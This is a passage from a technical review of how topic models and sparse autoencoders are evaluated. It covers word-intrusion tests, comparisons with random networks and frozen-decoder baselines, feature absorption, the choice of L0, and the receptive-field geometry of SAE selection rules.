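In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) compared model fit with human judgement. They fitted LDA and two related models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. In the word-intrusion test, people saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with a word from another topic, and had to pick out the intruder. This is easy in a list such as "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". In a second test, they saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and had to pick out the topic that the model had not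 assigned to the document. Eight people did each task.

The correlated topic model, which allows topics to be correlated, usually predicted unseen documents best but did worst in the human tests. Across the models, those that predicted better tended to agree less with human judgments. One LDA topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic.

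Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the word-intrusion test may have been biased against the correlated topic model, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. People's judgements also measure whether a topic makes sense to them, not whether it is a true topic. If a model split English into two dialects, the top words of each would all be English, and people would easily spot a French intruder.

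Recent studies have mostly questioned the automatic scores that researchers use in place of human judgments. The usual score, coherence, measures how often a topic's top words occur together. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) tested several methods on a specialist corpus. BERTopic, which clusters vector representations of documents, scored 0.900 in word intrusion but had the second-lowest coherence, although the confidence intervals were wide. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) found that the relation between coherence and human ratings varied with the model and corpus when topics changed over time. Language models can't simply replace human raters either. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), ratings by GPT-3.5-Turbo missed subtleties in how people interpreted topics.

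### Random seeds and the number of topics

LDA starts from random values, so two runs on the same text can produce different topics. As with clusters, researchers often take agreement between runs as a sign that the topics are real. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, tested this on 50 artificial corpora, each with 1,000 documents and the same ten topics. They fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times with different random seeds, and repeated the experiment for five kinds of topics, from ones with no words in common to ones that overlapped heavily.

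For all five kinds, the topics' full word probabilities were more similar between runs than between the runs and the truth. When only the ten most probable words were compared, LDA recovered completely separate topics almost perfectly, but for most overlapping topics the runs still agreed with each other better than with the truth.

LDA often failed the language test, but it succeeded with separate topics when Magsarjav and colleagues fitted it with Gibbs sampling. Their topics were about equally common. Lancichinetti and colleagues had also found that asymmetric LDA fitted with Gibbs sampling did well when the languages were equally common, but it still struggled with large corpora in which they were not. Much of the failure on equally common topics therefore seems to come from variational inference rather than LDA itself. LDA still struggles with either fitting method when the topics are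 not equally common.

The chosen number of topics, K, also matters. Magsarjav and colleagues varied K from 5 to 20 and found that agreement between runs usually reached its best value, levelled off or changed noticeably near the true number, 10. This pattern was weakest for the most heavily overlapping topics. Coherence peaked at 10 for separate topics but was usually highest at smaller values of K for overlapping ones. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 discussion groups, agreement between runs on the top words was best near K = 20, while coherence kept rising beyond that.

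Methods that infer the number of topics can still find too many. When Shi, Gerlach and colleagues planted ten topics, the hierarchical Dirichlet process, an extension of LDA that infers this number, found more than ten and probably split true topics. They also gradually weakened the topics. Below about 30% of full strength, none of the four algorithms recovered any of the structure, yet TopicMapping reported far too many topics in very weakly structured corpora.

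### How far the comparison with SAEs goes

LDA and SAEs have four relevant properties in common, although they differ in the details.

| Property | LDA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Additive parts | Word probabilities are a weighted sum of topics | An activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions |
| Competition | Topic shares sum to 1 | TopK limits the number of active latents; ReLU sets no limit |
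| Preset number of parts | The researcher chooses K | The researcher chooses the number of latents |
| Labels given afterwards | People read a topic's most probable words | People or language models read the inputs that activate a latent |

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, make the connection mathematically. They model an embedding, a vector that represents a whole document or image, as a sum of contributions plus noise. Each contribution belongs to one topic, as a word does in LDA, and adds some of that topic's direction. They assume that the contributions are small and numerous, that each points exactly along its topic's direction, and that the topics' total strengths are independent. The most probable strengths a for an embedding x then minimize

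‖x − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + β Σₖ aₖ, with every aₖ ≥ 0

Here W contains the topic directions, σ² is the noise variance, and β sets the penalty on total strength. This is the standard SAE loss with a penalty on absolute values. TopK replaces the assumption of many small contributions with a fixed limit on the number of active topics.

The model differs from LDA in its independence assumption. The strengths of latents don't have to sum to 1, so one can rise without another falling. The distortions that Gerlach and colleagues found in LDA's topic shares therefore need not occur in SAEs. However, two latents with similar directions can still make each other redundant in reconstructing the activation. The trade-off in the language test should also carry over, because splitting a common feature can reduce the total error more than separating two rare ones. SAEs have many more latents than LDA has topics,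 which makes merging less necessary but doesn't prevent splitting, which still occurred with the six journals when K rose to 20 or 30.

To compare their SAEs with ordinary topic models, Girrbach and Akata merged 3,072 latents into between 50 and 500 topics. With 50 topics, a language model picked out the word that didn't belong in a topic 54% of the time, against 45% for the next-best method and 17% for guessing. The topics were therefore relatively coherent, but Girrbach and Akata merged the latents with k-means, which requires choosing the number of topics in advance.

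The comparison fails because LDA models counts and SAEs model vectors. A topic can only add words to a document, whereas the directions in an SAE can cancel each other out, as in the pentagon example. We therefore cannot use error rates from artificial texts to estimate how often SAEs split or merge features.

A corpus also has no base model to intervene on, so nobody can weaken "biology" in the process that produced an abstract and see which words change. With an SAE, researchers can change a latent and observe the base model's output, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent. Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are better understood as themes than as directions for steering a model. Their derivation cannot establish this, because it describes how an embedding is composed, not what the base model does with it.

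## Sparse autoencoders tested against random networks and random parts

Unlike a topic model, an SAE has a base model behind its data, so researchers can randomize either the base model or the SAE. They can fit an ordinary SAE to a network with random weights, or keep the trained network and fix part of the SAE at random values. In two recent large-scale studies, the randomized versions scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones on several standard measures of SAE quality.

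### How language models score latents

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine, so researchers often use automatic interpretability scoring. A language model reads passages in which a latent fires strongly and writes a short explanation, such as "the colour black". A language model then uses only this explanation to predict where the latent fires in other passages. The better the predictions, the more interpretable researchers take the latent to be.

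In a version called detection, the model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on them. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

The score depends only on when a latent fires and how easy that is to put into words. A latent that fires on every occurrence of the word "vegetables" and on nothing else would score almost perfectly, even in a network that had learned nothing.

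### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
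|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | The same kind of noise | One fixed random vector per token |
| Step 0 | The model's random values before training | One fixed random vector per token |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

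Only the control removes information about which token the network is processing. In the other versions, a token always has the same embedding, and each layer adds to the running activation instead of replacing it, so some of that embedding remains in the later layers.

The SAEs used TopK with k = 32 and had 64 latents for each entry in the activation. For the largest model, that is about 262,000 latents, or roughly five per vocabulary token. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, sampled 100 of its latents, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the explanations and make the predictions.

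At all five sizes, the trained and randomized networks had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. Training on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern in the two models where this was tested. Neither did changing the number of latents or lowering k to 16 in the 160-million-parameter model.

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents still differed in how abstract they were. For the passages that activated a latent most, they calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. They used the entropy of these shares, −Σ pₜ log pₜ, as a rough measure of abstractness. It is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens.

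They also published scores for individual latents of the largest model, two at random from each of eight layers. Averaging them for the trained and step-0 versions gives:

| | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Entropy, trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Entropy, step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The average AUROC over all eight layers is 0.85 for the trained network and 0.84 for the random one. Each cell covers only eight latents, so small differences in score mean little. But the gap in entropy at the later layers is large, and it matches the full samples, where entropy rose with depth in the trained networks and stayed low in the random ones.

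One latent at layer 20 of the trained network fires on parts of the names Dunham, Jolie and Colman, which all belong to actresses. A latent from the same layer of the random network, at step 0, fires on "Christie", whether the text is about a governor, an actress or a hospital. Latents that fire on a particular word regardless of context are easy to explain, which raises the random network's average score. The trained network's later latents are harder to describe, which lowers its average. A higher score can therefore mean only that the latents are simpler.

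High entropy suggests that a latent is abstract only when its AUROC is also high, and Heap and colleagues saw that combination only in the trained network. Three of the sixteen trained latents in the sample had an entropy above 0.4 and an AUROC above 0.85. Sampled latents from the control had entropies of about 0.6 because they fired on unrelated tokens, and their AUROC was near 0.5. No step-0 latent had an entropy above 0.16.

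Other standard metrics were little better at distinguishing the trained network from the randomized ones. Explained variance in the randomized networks was closer to the trained network's than to the control's. Another metric, loss recovered, measures how well the base model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. It depends on what the model learned, but it can't be used to compare these networks because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

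### Replies to the random-network result

Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring was at fault. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the first version of the study, one commenter argued that SAEs on random networks find latents for single tokens, and that these are the easiest for a language model to explain. The commenter also noted that all three random-network latents in the study's appendix were single-token latents.

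The discussion also quotes an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. By examining latents themselves, they found a difference between trained and random networks that automatic scores later did not show, though they presumably knew which latents came from the random model. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of board-game models that distinguished trained from random networks.

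The entropy results support this reply for the later layers, but less so for the early ones, where the trained network's latents were also mostly tied to particular tokens. A random network can produce a latent like one for "black" at layer 4, so finding such a latent is weak evidence of what the model learned, even if the latent is accurate.

Heap and colleagues later narrowed their claim. The first version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The ICLR 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, states the conclusion in terms of average scores and adds that SAEs may capture information in trained networks that random networks lack.

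### Whether random networks preserve sparse structure or add it

It is still surprising that activations from a random network have a good sparse decomposition. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The text may already have sparse structure that the random network preserves, or the network may create some of that structure itself.

The first explanation is easy to justify for a single linear layer. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse code, the columns of D are the feature directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

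Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Each feature has a new direction, but the code z is unchanged, so the same few features are on. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed three sparse features in a plane through a small random network with ReLU units. The output still had a distinct arm for each feature, with fewer points between the arms than before.

A larger simulation supports the second explanation. The researchers generated vectors from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. They fitted SAEs to both datasets, then passed both through a random two-layer network and fitted SAEs to the outputs. Before the network, the vectors could be encoded much more sparsely than the noise at the same explained variance. Afterwards the difference was small, because both sets of outputs could be encoded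 fairly sparsely. Word vectors and their matching noise also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues don't decide between the explanations, and each may account for something different. The simulations measure sparsity, not whether anyone can describe the latents. In the main experiment's control, however, the latents became uninterpretable as soon as the input no longer identified the tokens. A random network may therefore make activations sparser by itself, while the latents' apparent meanings come from the text.

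### Fixing parts of the SAE at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the base model alone and restricted the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when and how strongly it fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
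- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The results below are for BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. In these tests, an average of 160 latents were active per token.

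| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a certain property, such as a language or a sentiment, from texts without it. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this latent, and guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another. After latent values are successfully copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

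In automatic interpretability scoring, accuracy was 90% for the fully trained SAE, about 87% for the soft-frozen decoder, and 50% for guessing. Some of the baselines' latents also seemed to have abstract meanings, such as words expressing kindness and the names of sports teams.

The abstract summarizes these results as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline came that close on all three measures.

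An edit that changed nothing would get an editing score of 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, or 0.5 on average. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to that. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn little from the small gaps between them and the baselines there.

### How much the frozen baselines can still learn

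The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point w₀ can be written as

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to w₀. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature's direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every w₀, so training can choose u to match the feature and give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of some latent being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is right for an exact match, but a latent can be useful with much less.

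They also tried stricter limits. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a feature. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64, the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69. The scores therefore depend only weakly on how far the directions can move, which is a problem for using them as evidence that the directions are correct.

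Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent fires, which is all that probing and interpretability scoring measure, so freezing the encoder is the harder test for these two metrics. It lowered the probing score from 0.72 to 0.64, and only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, which shows that training the encoder does improve which inputs the latents fire on. Random encoder directions still kept more than half of the probing score's margin above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since a few of 73,728 random latents will match almost any concept by luck.

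Each metric had 30 comparisons across two SAE designs and three model layers. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. A few baselines failed to train at all, so these counts somewhat overstate the trained SAEs' advantage. But with only three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

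Some of the gaps may also be too small for the metrics to detect reliably. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one published SAE five times with different random seeds, using the same layer of the same Gemma model. For probing with one latent, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A newer version of the test, with 113 data sets instead of 5, lowered this threshold to 0.004 and would allow a much more precise comparison with the frozen baselines.

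Chanin also used artificial activations with 16,384 known features to check whether the metrics reflect how closely an SAE matches the true features. Probing did reasonably well, as SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones usually scored higher. However, probes using 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another metric, which tests whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of 35 trained ones, so a poor score does not prove that a decomposition is poor either.

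### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own test with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance but found almost none of them. In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. The rarest appeared in about three of every million samples and the most common in about 6%. Both methods explained 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK found 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU found 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common.

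The uneven feature frequencies explain much of the gap between 9% and 71%. The most common 9% of features each appear in more than 2.5% of the samples, and together they make up about 60% of all feature occurrences. An SAE that found only these would explain roughly 60% of the variance. The features it found would be real, but anyone who took its dictionary as complete would miss more than 90% of the real features.

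That explanation fails when all features are equally common, but reconstruction is still easy. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given vector, so subtracting the part along it removes about 12% of the squared length. An ideal search that repeated this step for each of the 20 latents allowed would explain over 90% of the variance with directions unrelated to the true ones. An SAE does worse because it has to choose its latents in a single pass, but explaining 67% of the variance is still weak evidence that it has found the true directions.

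Recovery depended heavily on the choice of SAE. Plain TopK found nearly all of the features when they were equally common, but 43% when some were more common than others. The abstract of the February 2026 preprint of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* stated that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract of the ICML conference version limits the first claim to three of four designs, which found 7% to 9%, and concludes more narrowly that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery.

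Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on artificial data with hierarchies and correlations. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and the nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs. With 100 active latents, it was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the others.

They nonetheless dismiss TopK's advantage as an artifact of artificial data, because frozen versions of TopK scored close to the trained version on Gemma. This doesn't follow, because if a frozen SAE can score well without finding the features, similar scores can't show that the trained SAE failed to find them. Whether TopK recovers more features in real language models remains open.

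### Which errors each comparison can detect

The comparisons in the two studies can detect the following errors.

| Comparison | What it removes | What a high score there would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Everything learned in the randomized weights | Misattribution: the text or the architecture can produce the result without learning |
| Control with new embeddings each time | The identity of the tokens | Invention: the scoring finds meaning where the input has none |
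| Frozen or soft-frozen decoder | Some or all learning of the latents' directions | The metric cannot confirm that the directions are right |
| Frozen encoder | Learned directions for deciding when latents fire | The metric cannot confirm that the latents fire on the right inputs |

Detecting distortion still requires planted features, which may not behave like real ones. Korznikov and colleagues address a similar concern about their frozen decoder, which uses random directions. They also draw those directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, much like the matched surrogates in statistics.

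None of the comparisons shows that a particular latent is an artifact. If nearly random directions can give 87% accuracy, then 90% is weak evidence that an SAE found the right directions. The latent for actresses' names may still correspond to something the model learned. A researcher could test this by looking for a similar latent in many SAEs fitted to random networks, using the same text and the same number of latents.

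The same procedure applies to groups of latents, except that the researcher must also repeat the search for groups on each random network. The embeddings must be random too, because an otherwise random network with trained embeddings can contain learned relations between words. A group that appeared in both that network and the trained one could still be something the model had learned.

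## Competing features and known hierarchies

SAEs tested on data with known features often recover those features incorrectly when one feature implies another, as "lion" implies "starts with L", or when correlated features compete for too few active latents.

### Why a general latent develops holes

Suppose a base model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, f₁ and f₂. The token "lamp" gives the activation f₁, and "lion" gives f₁ + f₂ because it also starts with L. "Starts with L" is the parent feature and "lion" is the child, which never occurs without the parent.

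A faithful code has one latent for each feature. But the "lion" latent could instead point halfway between the two feature directions, along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and reconstruct "lion" by itself. The "starts with L" latent then has to stay off for "lion". A linear encoder can do this with the score (f₁ − f₂)·x, which is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

| | Honest code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" latent on "lamp" | 1 | 1 |
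| "Starts with L" latent on "lion" | 1 | 0 |
| "Lion" latent on "lion" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty for "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both codes reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If "lion" has probability p and all other words starting with L have probability q, the average penalty is 2p + q for the honest code and 1.41p + q for the absorbed code. The absorbed code therefore has the lower loss no matter how rare "lion" is or how small the weight on sparsity. TopK has no penalty, but the absorbed code frees one of the k places for another latent.

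*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss. The proof lets the "lion" direction be longer than 1, which reduces the absorbed penalty further, to p + q. The paper also showed that the penalty falls steadily as the "lion" latent includes more of the parent's direction, so training can reach absorption gradually.

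The hole appears in the general latent because "starts with L" often occurs without "lion". Adding the "lion" direction to that latent would therefore spoil the reconstruction of other words, such as "lamp".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. When the hierarchy was less strict, with feature 1 appearing without feature 0 in 5% of cases, the latent for feature 0 fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

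After absorption, a co-activation table would show that the "lion" and "starts with L" latents are never active together, even though every "lion" token starts with L. The sparsity penalty has made a category and its subcategory look mutually exclusive.

### First letters in a language model

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task, because the correct answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. They examined Google DeepMind's published SAEs for this model, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the first letter from the activations.

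One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S, but on "short" it was replaced by a latent that fired on variants of that word. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

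The researchers then tested whether the base model used this contribution. They removed one latent at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first deleted its component along the probe direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, and the SAE had stored it under a different latent.

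They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on two other language models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent has a dominant effect. The count also covers only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma, because in later layers the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

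In ordinary feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. At layer 0, the latent for "l" split into one that fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on words starting with a capital "L". Together they still covered the letter, and a researcher could easily recognise both. Absorption instead creates exceptions that are harder to notice because they follow no obvious pattern.

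*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reviews several later designs meant to prevent absorption. Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption than standard SAEs on artificial data whose features form a tree. SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose their latents one after another, also capture hierarchies that standard SAEs miss. Tree SAE builds a hierarchy into the SAE itself. Its developers argue that a child latent firing only when its parent fires is not enough to establish a hierarchy of meaning, and they add a condition on reconstruction.

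### Too few or too many active latents

Absorption can occur even when reconstruction is perfect. A different distortion arises when an SAE has too few active latents to reconstruct the activation properly. Researchers usually treat the average number of active latents, called L0, as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present.

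Suppose a latent for feature 1 fires on two equally common kinds of input, one with feature 1 alone and one with features 1 and 0 together, and no other latent can fire. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the squared error is 0 on the first kind and 1 on the second, or 0.5 on average. Tilting it to 0.85 of feature 1 plus 0.53 of feature 0 lowers the average error to 0.19, even though the correct direction is feature 1 alone.

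In their smallest simulation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, so the correct L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, so was this component.

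This mixing can create false groups. Two latents that each tilt towards feature 0, as in the example, have a cosine similarity of 0.28 even if their own features are perpendicular and uncorrelated. A researcher who grouped latents by direction might report a family that exists only because L0 was too low.

The next simulation had 50 features and a correct L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and at an L0 of 18, some latents did, though many were still correct. The researchers also built an SAE from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, but at a low L0 an SAE with the wrong features can score better than one with the true features.

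To find the right L0 without knowing the features, they suggest measuring how strongly activations project onto the latents' directions:

1. Train SAEs with a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, take a batch of activations and compute the projection of every activation onto every latent's direction.
3. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest, and read off the value at position n times the batch size, where n is well above any plausible L0.
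4. Choose the L0 for which this value is lowest.

If each latent represents one feature, most latents are unrelated to a given activation, so the value should be close to zero. Latents that mix many features project onto almost every activation, which raises the value. In the 50-feature simulation, the value was lowest at the correct L0 of 11 for both settings of n tested.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents identified known properties of text best when L0 was near 200. They conclude that most published SAEs are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

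The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker in language models than in the simulations. In one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a long range, and its lowest point was in that range rather than at the bend near 200. In the earlier study of spelling, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the second half. The SAEs and tasks were different, but this suggests that the best L0 depends on the feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

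### Splitting one cluster and overlooking another feature

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) shows with a two-cluster experiment that more latents can also reduce the loss when the data contain nothing further to find. The thousand random latents beat the best two because most of the variation lies within the clusters. The cluster centres are at distance 2 from the origin in opposite directions, and every point has noise of variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, so the average squared length of a point is 4 + 100 = 104. Two latents on the line through the centres can account for at most 5 of this, or about 5%. Additional latents can account for some of the remaining 95%, although it is only noise.

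When Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE with just two latents, it found the two clusters for penalty weights between about 1 and 3. But SAEs with many latents used many of them, whatever the penalty. So only a researcher who already knew there were two clusters could have gotten the two-part answer.

The same study looked at how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified which parts of the model perform this task. SAEs split one attribute, the order of the two names, over at least ten latents. These latents were more alike across random seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so random differences between runs do not fully explain the splitting. As with clustering, this repeatability does not prove that the divisions exist in the model.

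The researchers also found a feature that SAEs largely failed to capture. One component of the model represents both the name that should come next (Mary) and the repeated name (John), and deleting either changes the output by a similar amount. Over a wide range of settings, SAEs often learned a latent for each of the data set's 216 names in Mary's role, but for no more than 22 names in John's role.

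The vectors for names in Mary's role were slightly longer, which gives them more weight in the reconstruction error. When the researchers shortened these vectors, SAEs found more latents for names in John's role. A simulation with random vectors of two lengths produced a similar imbalance. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the base model lacks the feature or does not use it.

### The geometry that each selection rule assumes

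Hindupur and colleagues give a general reason why different SAEs find different concepts. They describe the selection step as a projection, which replaces the scores with the closest code in some permitted set. ReLU permits every code without negative values, and TopK also limits the code to at most k active latents. The permitted set determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent fires. A latent can represent a concept cleanly only if its receptive field can match the region the concept occupies.

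For ReLU, this is the set of all x with wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i. This set is one side of the flat boundary described earlier.

Under TopK, a latent's receptive field also depends on the other latents it competes with. Suppose that k = 1 and that three latents in a plane have encoder directions of equal length at 0°, 120° and 240°, with no constants. Each latent fires on a wedge 120° wide, so the latent at 0° fires between −60° and 60°. Adding a fourth latent at 60° shrinks this wedge to between −60° and 30°, although the weights of the latent at 0° have not changed. In higher dimensions the wedges become pyramids, and when k is larger a latent's receptive field is a union of several pyramids.

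| Selection rule | Receptive field | Concepts that fit | Concepts that cause problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Separable from all others by a flat boundary | Surrounded by other concepts |
| TopK | A union of pyramids | Separable by angle, all with the same dimension | Same direction but different magnitude; unequal dimensions |
| SpaDE | A region defined by distances to learned points | Separable by distance | Close together or overlapping |

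Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE. It measures an activation's distance to each learned point and converts these distances into a code whose values sum to 1. Nearby points get the largest values and distant ones get zero, so the number of active latents can vary.

They tested these predictions on the artificial clusters described earlier. In two dimensions, where ReLU and JumpReLU could not isolate the cluster near the origin, TopK's five best latents had fairly low F1 scores on average, both for this cluster and for one that was easy to separate. SpaDE had a latent with a perfect F1 score for each. On the five clusters with different dimensions, SpaDE, unlike TopK, used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and its latents for different clusters did not fire together. However, it sometimes split a single cluster, as k-means does.

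They also trained a small language model on sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew every word's part of speech. SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech with perfect F1 scores, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents were less accurate. In every design except SpaDE, some latents for different parts of speech fired together. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE again had the most accurate latents for ten classes of image, with perfect scores for some, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

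These tests somewhat favour SpaDE because the concepts in all of them are mutually exclusive, which suits a method that describes an activation by the points closest to it. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that latents should fire together when concepts overlap. Parts of speech and image classes are also labels for the data, and the base model may not divide its activations the same way. The results still show that two SAEs of the same type can agree because they share an assumption, so agreement between different types is better evidence.

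### Distortions that better training cannot remove

Some of these distortions are present even in the solution with the lowest loss. Others arise because training stops at a worse solution, and more thorough training can correct only these.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal solution must meet. The analysis uses the standard loss with a penalty on absolute values and assumes a perfect encoder. For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, take all inputs on which latent 1 is off. Let z₂ be the value of latent 2 and m₂ its average over all inputs. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

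z₂/m₂ − 1

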